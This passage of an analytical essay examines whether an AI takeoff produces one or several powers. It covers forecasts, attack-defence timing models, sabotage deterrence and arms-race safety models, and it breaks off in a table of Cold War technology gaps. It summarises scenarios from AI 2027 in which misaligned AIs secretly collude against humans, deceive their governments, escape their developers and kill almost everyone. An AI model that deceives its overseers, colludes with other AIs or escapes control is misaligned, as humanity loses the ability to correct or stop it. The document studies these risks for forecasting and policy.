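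*Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* argues that power cannot keep shifting for long, because if several groups gain a decisive advantage in turn, one of them will probably use it to secure its position. It gives a 17% chance that one nation ends up in control, a 25% chance that no nation gains a decisive advantage this century or the one that does gives it up, and a 58% chance that humanity is destroyed or disempowered. These are one forecaster's guesses, and they don't show how likely power is to end up in one place, because the 58% covers takeovers by one AI and by several, and the 25% includes worlds in which rival states form a singleton through a treaty enforced by superintelligent AIs.

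AIs might make such arrangements more easily than people do. *trade or merge?* (Dai 2008) compares two AIs with two companies that want to cooperate. Companies can trade, which requires bargaining and enforcing contracts, or merge, which avoids some of that work but makes it harder to ensure that managers serve the owners. Merging might suit AIs much better, because they could build a third AI to pursue both their aims. Dai's later post, *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, describes this as combining their utility functions, the numerical scores by which each ranks outcomes.

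The simplest way to combine two AIs' goals is a weighted sum, but this can leave one AI with nothing. Suppose one AI wants paperclips, the other wants staples, and a tonne of steel makes equal numbers of either. A successor that values a paperclip at 0.6 and a staple at 0.4 will make only paperclips, so the AI that wants staples would be foolish to agree. The two could instead draw lots, or build a fixed division of the steel into the successor's goal. Today's AIs cannot merge, and the ability may come gradually. Dai also notes that an AI that lets people shut it down or change it could hardly merge with one that does not, which suggests that AIs outside human control would find it easiest to combine.

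*AI 2027* (2025), which Kokotajlo helped to write, describes such a merger. In one of its two endings, the leading American and Chinese AI developers both build superintelligences with aims of their own. The two AIs secretly agree to support each other against humans, while each persuades its own government that the other country is preparing terrible weapons. In 2029 they propose a peace deal under which a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, will replace them both. Consensus-1 pursues a compromise between the two AIs' aims, though the governments believe it will serve America and China. It kills almost everyone in 2030, less than two years after the world first had two superintelligences.

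The scenario also explains how the two sides could make the exchange without trusting each other. They replace their systems in stages and inspect each other's progress. If one side cheats when the work is 30% complete, it has to fight the 30% of its own computers that already run the new AI, as well as all of its opponent's computers. Cheating becomes harder as the replacement goes on.

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a second scenario from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, starts with more competitors. Three American companies are within a month of each other in 2027. Two of them merge that October, and in November the president forces the third to sell the merged company most of its computing power. The three remaining AIs, two of them misaligned, agree to divide the universe. China's AI gets 50%, an AI that has escaped from the third company gets 25%, and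 the aligned AI gets 25% to use on behalf of the United States and its allies. Another Consensus-1 enforces the division.

The author tried other endings, ran into problems with them, and could not tell whether the convergence was "some genuinely interesting feature of reality" or a lack of imagination. The idea came from *AI 2027*, so the second scenario does not independently support it. Kokotajlo found the sequence a little too fast and too optimistic, though he said similar things often happen in the group's role-playing exercises. The scenarios do show that a close race among several companies can end with one authority even if no company wins outright. In the second, the three AIs keep their separate aims and shares, but none can break the agreement.

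People could also try to keep several powers in place by slowing all of them down. Kokotajlo and his co-authors proposed a plan like this, "AI 2040", in 2026. According to Lawfare, the United States and China would be extremely open about their AI research under the plan, to prevent a race and delay superintelligence.

International cooperation could instead produce the strongest single power. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers how the first project to build AGI might become a world government without anyone planning it. The project's board would decide what its AI was aligned to. If AGI then quickly led to superintelligence, the project might be able to automate almost the whole economy, disarm other militaries without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building a rival. Nobody could force the project to give that power back, though it could choose to.

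According to the note, this is more likely the faster AI improves, the longer the rapid improvement lasts, and the less the project depends on outsiders. A private company is the least likely to get that far, because its government could watch it and take control. If a single government ran the project, other countries might threaten war or withhold parts needed to make chips unless it shared its AI. A consortium of governments would face fewer such threats, since it could include the whole chip supply chain and leave fewer rivals outside. Countries that joined forces to stop any one of them from dominating might therefore create a project that nobody could check. The note suggests making the consortium's arrangements explicitly temporary, with a binding agreement to renegotiate them after some years.

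A takeoff of several years mainly prevents one project from winning before any other has properly started. It also makes it hard for a company that relies mostly on public research to build a large lead. But a project that makes much of the progress itself could still win, and so could a bloc that produces more than half of the world's output and keeps its technology from spreading. Several powers could also survive the takeoff and then merge, or bind themselves to an authority that none of them can overrule, so slowness raises the chance of a multipolar takeoff more than the chance of a lasting multipolar outcome.

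## Is it takeoff speed, or the time needed to attack and defend, that decides?

Bostrom compared the leader's head start with the length of the takeoff. In their draft "The Polarity Problem", Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein instead compare the head start with the time one AI needs to disable another and the time the other needs to protect itself. In their simplest model, the length of the takeoff doesn't affect how many AIs survive.

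### The lag-attack-defence model

The model has two AIs, and both seek power. The first wants to stop the second from ever interfering with its plans, so it attacks as soon as it can. The second expects this and defends itself as soon as it can. The result depends on four lengths of time:

- *Takeoff time* (*T*) runs from the moment an AI comes into existence until it is pursuing its goals on its own and is able to plan and carry out an attack or a defence.
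- *Lag time* (*L*) is how long after the first AI's takeoff begins the second AI's takeoff begins.
- *Attack time* (*A*) is how long an AI needs, once its takeoff is over, to plan and carry out an attack.
- *Defence time* (*D*) is how long it needs, once its takeoff is over, to plan and carry out a defence.

An attack, in this model, is anything that permanently disempowers an opponent with no defence in place. A completed defence stops every attack.

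Counting from the start of the first AI's takeoff, its attack is ready at *T* + *A*. The second AI starts *L* later, so its defence is ready at *L* + *T* + *D*. The first AI wins outright if its attack is ready sooner:

*T* + *A* < *L* + *T* + *D*

Takeoff time appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

*A* < *L* + *D*

Suppose the leader is two months ahead of its rival, its attack takes one month to prepare, and the rival's defence takes two weeks. If takeoff lasts five years, the attack is ready after 61 months and the defence after 62.5. If takeoff lasts one month, the attack is ready after two months and the defence after 3.5. In both cases, the attack is ready six weeks before the defence.

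The condition can also be written as *L* > *A* − *D*. The leader wins if its lead is longer than the extra time that attacking takes compared with defending. Slowing the takeoff therefore does nothing by itself to keep several powers standing. A close race does help, but only if defence is quicker than attack. If defence takes longer, *A* − *D* is negative and no lead is short enough to save the follower, so two projects that start a day apart still end with one winner. (An exact tie is awkward for the model, which has to call one of the AIs the attacker. If both struck at the same moment, each might disable the other.)

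### From times to probabilities

Nobody knows these times, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein show how to work with guesses. One method needs only the order of the three times that matter. If either the lag or the defence time is longer than the attack time, the first AI wins. Their example imagines someone who expects the lag to be months, attack and defence to take days, and defence to take about half as long as attack. That person might assign these probabilities:

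| Order, longest first | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lag, attack, defence | 0.70 | One winner |
| Lag, defence, attack | 0.20 | One winner |
| Defence, attack, lag | 0.01 | One winner |
| Defence, lag, attack | 0.01 | One winner |
| Attack, lag, defence | 0.04 | Depends on the figures |
| Attack, defence, lag | 0.04 | Depends on the figures |

The first four rows add up to 0.92, which is a lower bound because the first AI can also win in the last two rows. For example, an attack that takes ten days fails if the lag is four days and the defence takes three, but succeeds if the lag is eight days and the defence takes seven. The result is high because the example assumes a lag of months and an attack of days, and the draft gives no evidence for those figures.

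The other method assumes that the lag, the attack time and the defence time are normally distributed, each with its own average and spread. If the units are days and the averages are 15 for lag, 30 for attack and 3 for defence, the defence is ready 12 days before the attack on average. The draft's standard deviations are three days for lag and attack and one day for defence, which makes the chance of a single winner about 0.003. With averages of 60 for lag, 6 for attack and 3 for defence, the chance is almost 1.

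Small changes in the assumptions greatly change the probability of a single winner. If the average lag in the 0.003 example were 27 days instead of 15, the probability would be 50%, and at 39 days it would be 99.7%. The extreme values also depend on narrow spreads. If the standard deviations for lag and attack were each ten days, which is still confident for events that have never happened, the probability in the original example would rise from 0.003 to about 0.2.

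### AIs that choose whether to attack

In the simple model the leader always attacks. A more realistic AI would consider what it stands to lose. If *W* is the value it places on attacking and winning, *F* on attacking and failing, and *N* on not attacking, it attacks when its chance of success is greater than

(*N* − *F*) ÷ (*W* − *F*)

If an AI values winning at 100, a failed attack at 0 and leaving its rival alone at 10, it attacks when its chance of success is above 10%. If trade with the rival raises the value of peace to 60, and the threat of retaliation lowers the value of failure to −100, it needs a chance above 80%. A harsher penalty for failure therefore makes it more likely that several AIs survive. But Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect winning to be worth far more than either alternative, so they think a leader would almost always attack unless failure carried a substantial penalty.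 The follower would almost always defend, because being attacked without a defence is about as bad as having a defence fail.

They then let either AI take either role. A follower that attacks a defending leader succeeds only if the lag plus the time to attack is less than the time to defend (*L* + *A* < *D*). This is possible when defence is very slow, but the follower risks leaving itself undefended while the leader strikes first. They conclude that the leader would still usually attack and the follower would usually defend.

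An AI that does not know whether it is ahead has more reason to be cautious. It might be sure that the gap is six months but think it is as likely to be behind as ahead. Its attack is then less likely to succeed, and a rival's attack is more likely to reach it first. Both are reasons to defend, so uncertainty about who leads makes it more likely that several AIs survive.

Having more AIs also makes a single winner less likely. The winner has to beat every opponent, so it must meet the condition *A* < *L* + *D* against each of them while splitting its resources between the attacks. Each AI also has more potential attackers to guard against. If an attacker had a 90% chance of beating each of five rivals, and the chances were independent, it would beat all five only 59% of the time. The chances may well not be independent, because five AIs running on the same software could all be beaten through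 one flaw. For this reason, the draft recommends AIs with different weaknesses.

### Where takeoff speed comes back in

Takeoff time cancels out only on the assumption that both takeoffs last equally long. If they don't, the leader's effective lead is *L* plus the follower's takeoff time minus the leader's. A follower that is 10% slower falls another three days behind during a one-month takeoff, but another six months behind during a five-year one. A follower that is 10% faster, perhaps because it can copy the leader, catches up by the same amounts. A long takeoff therefore increases the effect of any difference in pace, which could either save the follower or lead to its defeat. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention one likely source of such a difference, an "alignment tax", where the extra constraints needed to align an AI might make it slightly less capable.

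The follower also has to finish its takeoff before it can start on a defence. The draft, which favours several survivors as the safer outcome for humanity, suggests that human engineers could give it a head start by finding and fixing flaws beforehand. Takeoff time then matters again, though the draft does not discuss this. Suppose that everyone starts using people and weaker AIs to strengthen their defences when the leader's takeoff begins, and that the work takes a year. The leader wins only if its takeoff time plus its attack time, *T* + *A*, is less than a year. If the attack takes one month, the leader wins after a six-month takeoff but fails after a two-year one. This is probably the best reason to think that a slow takeoff helps rivals survive, as long as they use the time and their defences still hold against a much more capable attacker.

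Another problem is that attacks in the model either succeed completely or fail completely, however capable the two sides are. Economists who study conflict generally make the chance of success depend on each side's strength. In one common rule, which Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest for future work, the leader's chance of winning is

*C*₁^*m* ÷ (*C*₁^*m* + *C*₂^*m*)

where *C*₁ and *C*₂ are the computing power that leader and follower spend on the conflict, and *m* sets how much an advantage counts. They accept that, once success depends on relative strength, the shape of the takeoff matters again.

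In the earlier example, the leader is three months ahead in a takeoff that multiplies ability by 1,000. If ability stands in for computing power and *m* is 1, the leader's chance is 54% in a ten-year takeoff, 85% in a one-year takeoff and 99.9% in a three-month takeoff. A higher *m* helps the leader even in a slow takeoff, and with *m* at 4, its chance in the ten-year case rises to about two in three.

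Another standard rule makes the chance of winning depend on the *difference* between the two sides' capabilities instead of the ratio. If a leader stays 1.2 times as capable while both sides grow steadily, the difference between them keeps growing. Under this rule, the leader would get closer to certain victory simply by waiting, even in a slow takeoff. Which rule suits AIs is an open question, and it matters as much as the length of the takeoff.

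Takeoff speed can also change the lag between the leader and the follower. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect the lag to shrink as more projects join, because they fill in the gaps between levels of ability, and to grow if progress comes in unpredictable jumps. A slow takeoff that attracts money and imitators would therefore shorten the lag. But a shorter lag can save the follower only if defence takes less time than attack, since otherwise the leader wins however short the lag is.

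Attack and defence times may also lengthen. The draft gives an example about scarce resources in which an attack takes 100 units of time, a defence takes 50 and the lag is 51. The leader wins narrowly, because the defence would be ready only at 101. If scarcity makes attack and defence take 50% longer but leaves the lag unchanged, the attack takes 150, the defence is ready at 126, and both AIs survive. Slower progress in general could have the same effect. But if the lag also grew by 50%, to 76.5, the leader would win again. The outcome therefore depends on whether the lag grows in proportion to the attack and defence times.

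The draft defines takeoff narrowly, as ending once an AI is free to act and able to attack or defend, which could be well before superintelligence. Improvement after that point still affects how quickly the AI can attack and defend, so the cancellation of *T* does not show that the whole path to superintelligence is irrelevant.

The model also assumes that the AIs can't bargain, because a leader could accept a concession and attack anyway. If they could make deals that held, more of them would probably survive. Another assumption is that the AIs meet only once, after which a successful defender is safe for good. Real defences need constant repair. If a rival had a 5% chance each year of a successful attack, its chance of succeeding at least once in 20 years would be 64%. But repeated encounters would also let the target of a failed attack retaliate, which could discourage rivals from attacking.

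### Does attack or defence take longer?

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein base their picture of conflict on computer security, and they lean towards attack being quicker when neither side has invested much. Suppose a system has 100 unknown flaws. If attacker and defender each find one at random, there is only a 1% chance that the defender has fixed the one the attacker found. If each finds 90, the attacker almost certainly has at least one that the defender missed. The defender has to find almost every flaw before the balance shifts, and the system is secure only when the defender has found all 100. Garfinkel and Dafoe, whose 2019 work the draft draws on, call this pattern "OD scaling", short for offensive-then-defensive, because low investment favours the attacker and high investment favours the defender.

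Assessments of AI's effect on this balance have become more pessimistic. The think tank CNAS (2025) judged that AI had on balance helped defenders so far, by letting them work at larger scale and respond to attacks in real time, but warned that this could change. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (February 2026) left open which side gains more. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) expects attackers to gain in the near term, because finding flaws, writing exploits (programs that use a flaw to break in) and deceiving people can readily be reduced to fewer, quicker steps. Defenders' work of checking alerts, coordinating teams and repairing complex systems is harder to speed up. In the longer run, according to the report, defenders could gain a structural advantage by continuously monitoring and repairing their systems, because they can see those systems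 better than an attacker can.

Training may add to the imbalance. Futurum Group's *Why AI Learned to Attack Before It Learned to Defend* (2026) points out that AI improves fastest at tasks where a computer can check success. A computer can easily test whether an exploit works, but not whether a system is secure.

Attackers have become quicker. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), published by the venture capital firm a16z, cites figures from the security company Mandiant. The average time between the disclosure of a flaw and the first attack that uses it fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to five in 2023, and by 2025 attacks came an average of seven days before disclosure. By the time AI agents arrived, professional attackers were already getting in before patches appeared, so AI does not explain most of that fall. But it does let less skilled people work at the same speed.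 In August 2026 one person directed a few hundred AI agents to attack print-management software used by schools and offices. The agents exploited two flaws disclosed four days earlier and, starting from an empty workspace, made their first break-in in under four hours. The campaign compromised 395 organisations in 48 countries.

Repairs take longer. According to Aspen Digital, Anthropic used AI to scan more than 1,000 open-source software projects and reported about 530 serious flaws to their maintainers. The maintainers had fixed only 75 by 22 May 2026, and several asked the company to slow down. A typical fix took about two weeks, according to Futurum Group. The backlog may since have grown, because Epoch AI (2026) counted around 1,550 serious flaws published by notable organisations in June, more than three times the monthly record before Anthropic announced its Claude Mythos Preview model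 in April. Much of this searching is defensive, and every fix leaves attackers one fewer flaw to use, but until a published flaw is fixed, attackers can also learn from the publication where to look.

Controlled contests look better for defenders. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) cites 23 contests between AI attackers and AI defenders, in which defenders patched 54.3% of vulnerabilities and attackers gained initial access in 28.3% of cases. The difference was no longer statistically significant when a defence counted as successful only if it also kept the system running and prevented every intrusion. A non-significant difference in 23 contests is weak evidence that the two sides are equal, though *Certifying Ghosts* calls this an equilibrium. The stricter test is also closer to the lag-attack-defence model, where one successful attack is enough.

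Speeding up both attack and defence can still change the balance between them. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models attackers who multiply while defenders look for flaws and patch them. In one version, the expected number of exploits stays finite only if attackers multiply more slowly than defenders discover flaws *and* more slowly than they patch them. In the paper's numerical example, AI speeds up patching, but discovery becomes the bottleneck and the expected number of exploits goes from finite to unlimited. As in the lag-attack-defence model, the relative speeds matter more than any single speed.

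For ordinary software in 2026, attack looks quicker than defence. If the same were true in the model, there would be a single winner however close the race. But an attack in the model has to disable a rival for good, which is much harder than breaking into a school's print server. An AI developer controls its own computers, so it can patch them without waiting for volunteers, and it can keep copies of its AI offline. A government that lost its AI might still have nuclear weapons. Each of these differences would make *A* longer, or *D* shorter, than in the cybersecurity figures.

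The lead is easier to estimate. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that one of the best downloadable models was about five months behind a leading closed model in cybersecurity. In the theoretical model, a follower that far behind would survive only if disabling it took more than five months longer than defending it. The leading rivals may be much closer together, in which case the follower could survive with a smaller advantage in defence.

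## Does a closer arms race make several winners more likely?

A closer race, meaning one with smaller leads, makes several winners more likely, provided that defending takes less time than attacking. A more intense race, in which rivals spend more and risk more to win, often makes several winners less likely, because it can shorten takeoff, reduce the number of projects and make them more secretive.

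A race can be close without being intense. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) say that a country or company is racing if it makes its decisions about AI mainly to reach AGI before anyone else. They thought that nobody was yet racing in this sense in 2025. Governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and developers were giving away many of their best models. Yet Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, put China only about six months behind the United States that year. A race can also be intense when one side is far ahead, as when the United States hurried to build an atomic bomb before Germany, which turned out to be years behind.

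The race may since have intensified on the American side. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes an American government determined to win, but still finds no sign that China is bent on racing to superintelligence.

### How an intense race can leave fewer winners

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan estimates how much racing might shorten takeoff, the period from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan models three laboratories that divide their computing power among customers, research that makes AI more capable, and research that makes it safer. In the model, takeoff lasts 18 months if the laboratories race and 69 months if a rule holds all three to the same research effort, set for their joint benefit.

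Gan took the 18-month figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and calculated only the 69-month one. So the comparison shows how much a rule might slow a race that fast, but is not independent evidence that a race would be that fast. The difference still matters a good deal for a follower. If takeoff multiplies ability by 1,000 at a steady rate, a six-month lead makes the leader 10 times as capable as its rival in the 18-month takeoff, but only 1.8 times as capable in the 69-month one. In Gan's model, growth speeds up. A racing laboratory needs about 15 months to get halfway up the capability scale and about three more to reach the top, so a rival three months behind would be only halfway up when the leader finished.

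Racing can also reduce the number of projects. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. If the US and Chinese governments each merged their countries' companies into a national project, the race would be between two projects. Both could still become powers, but the leader would be less likely to have a close rival, and each project would do a larger share of the world's research. Kokotajlo thought a project with a large enough share could win even a slow takeoff.

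Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that racing gives developers a reason to hide their ideas from competitors. A leader that keeps its discoveries secret while others publish theirs can widen a small lead.

Gan's model includes an extreme case of openness, in which every laboratory immediately publishes what it learns about capabilities. No laboratory can get ahead, so the race is as close as possible, yet the laboratories slow down to the 69-month pace. They have no prize to win by hurrying, and each one's research immediately makes everyone's AI more dangerous, including its own. Real openness falls short of this because developers release models late and keep some research private. Publishing also helps foreign rivals.

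### Theft and copying

A follower can catch up by stealing the leader's AI model instead of repeating its discoveries. Training a model produces a file of numbers called weights, and anyone with the file and suitable computers can run the model. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, AI companies generally reach level two or three on a five-level security scale. Only level five would stop a top-priority operation by a well-equipped state. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that companies could reach level four or five with a few months of quick fixes.

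Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar judgement in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, though he wants the United States to win the race. He expected better algorithms to give American companies an advantage worth 10 or even 100 times as much computing power, and expected China to steal those algorithms unless the companies tightened their security very soon. He disagreed with people who think the thieves would lack the necessary practical experience, arguing that Chinese companies already know how to train large models and that someone could explain the missing ideas in a one-hour call.

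However, theft does not always restore parity. A country that stole an AI able to do AI research might use it less cautiously than its owner and reach superintelligence first, replacing the owner as the single winner.

Followers can also copy a model legally, or nearly so. In *distillation*, a developer trains its own model on the answers of a better one, which requires only ordinary customer access. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite an argument by Miles Brundage and Grace Werner that extra data and computing power bring diminishing returns, so pushing the frontier forward costs more than catching up with it. Distillation depends on the leader selling access, though, so if a company kept its best model to itself for six months, rivals couldn't distil it during that time.

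### Is being one step ahead enough?

A follower that never catches up may still survive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI progress as a series of capability levels. An AI that could defeat today's countries might not defeat a country with an AI almost as good, and a decisive advantage might require, say, level 30 against level 15. They argue that people who favour racing seem to assume that at some point a one-level lead will be decisive. They also cite research by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe on earlier technologies. Ding and Dafoe doubt that AI will quickly bring military dominance. Armies would still need to have large numbers of weapons built.

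Aschenbrenner thinks a much smaller lead could be enough. He compares a lead of one to three years in superintelligence with the American-led coalition's lead over Iraq in the Gulf War of 1991, when its weapons were 20 to 30 years ahead. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours, losing 31 tanks and destroying more than 3,000. If AI improves itself rapidly, he writes, "a lead of mere months could be decisive", because a few months might separate human-level AI from substantially superhuman AI. He suggests the leader could then shut down its opponents' forces by hacking, before it had time to build much.

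The two positions are closer than they look, because Aschenbrenner's claim about months depends on AI rapidly improving itself. Suppose a decisive advantage requires a lead of 15 levels. If AI gains a level every six months, the leader must be seven and a half years ahead, but if it gains one every week, three and a half months is enough. The remaining dispute is over how many levels a winner needs and how fast AI will gain them.

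Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum respond separately to the fast case, arguing that rapid self-improvement makes people more likely to lose control of the leading AI, and that a country that has lost control of its AI has no decisive advantage. This is a good reason for a government not to race, but it gives little reason to expect several powers, because the escaped AI might itself be able to overrule everyone.

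Nuclear weapons could also protect a follower from the leader. Aschenbrenner expects the leader to find the follower's submarines and mobile missiles, disable them with tiny drones and shoot down whatever is left. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that this would not work reliably. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect them from networks and find other ways to deliver them. The attacker could also never test its plan in real conditions. If Fearon is right, a nuclear state could be far behind in AI and still be too dangerous for the leader to coerce.

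Rivals act on what they believe about this, whether or not it is true. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes a pitch to investors in which Anthropic predicted that companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up afterwards. The more people believe such predictions, the more intense the race becomes.

### Sabotaging the leader

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that states keep one another from winning. They call their plan Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear attack. If a state makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds, first covertly, then with open cyberattacks, and by bombing data centres only as a last resort. States that expect this response have little reason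 to make such a bid.

The sabotage has to come early because the loser of an AI race may be unable to retaliate. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares the two kinds of deterrence. In its nuclear case, a first strike is worthwhile only if the value of winning is greater than

(*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) ÷ *π*

where *I* is the cost of trying, *π* is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before they fly, and *D* is the damage from retaliation. If *I* is 1 and *D* is 100, a strike with a 50% chance of success must win something worth more than 102, and a strike with a 10% chance must win something worth more than 910. In the paper's model of an AGI race, a successful winner dominates the loser in every field, so no second strike holds it back.

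Wildeford and Delaney doubt that sabotage could deter anyone as reliably as nuclear weapons do. A missile launch is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, and a leader could take many small steps, none of which seemed worth a war. Rivals might not see those steps, as AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) also argues. Wildeford and Delaney add that a state might hide its data centres or spread training across many sites. A Chinese threat of sabotage may also not be believable, because the United States declared in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war.

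Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the clearest trigger for sabotage would be a large fleet of AIs designing the next generation without human help. They say most projections put superintelligence months to years after that, which leaves time to act. They also think frontier data centres are exposed targets, because the centres cost billions of dollars and give off too much heat to hide easily underground. A saboteur only has to disrupt the project, so it need not win a war or reveal itself.

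That last point partly answers another objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja attribute to Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND. The objection is that a state loses about as much by giving up its AI programme as by having it sabotaged, so it may as well continue and risk sabotage. But sabotage that deters nobody can still keep several powers in the race if it slows the leader enough for others to catch up. A defender of MAIM who replied to Wildeford and Delaney's post counted stealing a rival's weights as a kind of sabotage, since it also narrows the gap.

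Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect any such balance to be temporary. Better chips and algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a given level of AI, so a dangerous project will eventually fit in places that nobody can find or bomb. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves hope only to gain some years for states to build a system of inspections. Sabotage also works mainly between powerful states, and it gives a company no acceptable way to stop a competitor in its own country.

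Two proposals from RAND rely less on attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the AI industry more resilient, and Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint. Resilience would help a follower survive the leader's attacks, but it would equally protect a leader from sabotage.

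### Why a close race is dangerous even with one winner

So far the question has been how many powers a race leaves. A race can also make the winner's AI less safe. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, which a journal published in 2016, describe several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The payoffs are:

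| Result | Winner | Every other team |
|---|---|---|
| The AI works | 1 | 1 − *e* |
| Disaster | 0 | 0 |

Here *e* is enmity. At 0, a team does not care who wins, and at 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.3, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.7, the follower can win by choosing just under 0.4, and winning this way is worth almost 0.4 to it. Letting the leader win is worth only 0.7 × 0.5, or 0.35, so the follower cuts its precautions and the leader has to cut its own. They stop when the leader reaches 0.6, because winning and losing are then both worth 0.3 to the follower. The leader wins, with a 40% chance of disaster. If its lead were only 0.1, its safety level would fall to 0.2 by the same reasoning, and the chance of disaster would be 80%.

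In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. The closeness of the race and the level of enmity therefore affect safety separately. With a lead of 0.1, the leader takes every precaution if enmity is also 0.1, but has a 90% chance of causing a disaster if enmity is 1.

In this model, exactly one team wins, however close the race. The danger therefore exists even if the winner has no rivals left to fight. A close, hostile race raises the expected harm from a single winner as well as the chance of several winners.

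Aschenbrenner concludes from the same concern that the United States should seek a long lead. With a two-year lead, it could spend six months making its AI safe, but with a two-month lead it would have no margin. This works only if seeking a long lead does not make the rival race harder, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it probably would. In one of their illustrations, a country whose rival holds back gets a payoff of 3 whether or not it races, but a country whose rival races gets 1 for racing and 0 for holding back. Holding back therefore makes sense only if a country can expect its rival to hold back too, or persuade it to.

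Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for the average risk when nobody knows in advance which team will lead. The table applies them to teams whose capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 2, so differences in capability can matter twice as much as abandoning all precautions.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
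| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams, more enmity and more information usually make a disaster more likely in this model. Information raises the risk because a team that sees a rival close behind has a definite reason to cut its precautions, while a team that knows nothing can only guess whether cutting them would help. But when each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can make a disaster less likely, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. For example, if capabilities run from 0 to 5 and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk of disaster from 3% to about 1%.

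Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust and encouraging teams to merge. In the table's most hostile case with full information, merging five teams into two would lower the risk from 67% to 42%. Merging would also leave fewer teams that could gain power, so it could make a unipolar outcome more likely even as it makes the race safer.

### What later models change

The harmful effect of information depends partly on the model's rules. The teams choose their precautions without being able to make agreements, so they cannot use what they learn to check that a rival has kept its word. Gan cites a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance under a shared risk of disaster, and find it harder to keep to a slower pace when capabilities are hidden. Sarah Kreps, in the volume with Fearon's chapter, favours a faster and more open race because she thinks states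 are most likely to miscalculate while they are unsure how far their rivals have got. Brundage replies in the same volume that speed itself makes companies cut corners, as he thinks they already do. Openness may therefore help if rivals can use it to restrain one another, but do harm if they learn only that the race is close.

In Gan's model, any laboratory can also cause a catastrophe that destroys what all of them hoped to gain, whereas in *Racing to the Precipice* only the winner's precautions affect the risk. Adding laboratories gives each one a stronger incentive to race, and total risk rises in the cases Gan calculates. Gan uses the AI Futures Project's assumption that full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, and finds that a common rule on research effort would cut that chance to about 4%. Requiring every laboratory to put a quarter of its computing power into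 safety, while leaving it free to race, would cut it only to 54%.

A laboratory that slowed down alone would achieve much less, because its rivals would slow down only partly. Gan also expects little from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. It commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed, so each company still gains as much as before by going faster.

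People may also respond to a race differently from the teams in these models. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a high enough risk of disaster stops the racing. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people chose between safe and unsafe development in a simplified game. Their choices depended on how the competition was going, not on the size of the risk or their general willingness to take risks. Each player faced a private risk instead of a shared risk of catastrophe, so the game does not test Fudenberg and Koh's prediction directly. But it casts doubt on the idea that a long lead makes a race safe. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a follower far enough behind has no reason to compete, whereas in the experiment falling behind led people to take the unsafe option.

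## How large are the leads, and how fast is progress?

In late 2026 the leading American laboratories appear to be weeks or a few months apart, and the best downloadable models are three to seven months behind them. By the best-known measure, AI ability doubles in under four months. Leads this short, equal to one or two doublings, make several AI powers more likely than one. But nearly all these figures describe released models, and progress is speeding up.

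### Gaps in earlier technology races

The table gives the commonly cited dates of the first successful test or flight for the six Cold War races that Bostrom used. For multiple warheads, it gives the dates of deployment instead.

| Technology | First | Second | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 4 years |
| Fusion bomb | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, August 1953 | 9 months |
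| Intercontinental missile | Soviet Union, August 1957 | United States, November 1958 | 15 months |
| Satellite | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months |
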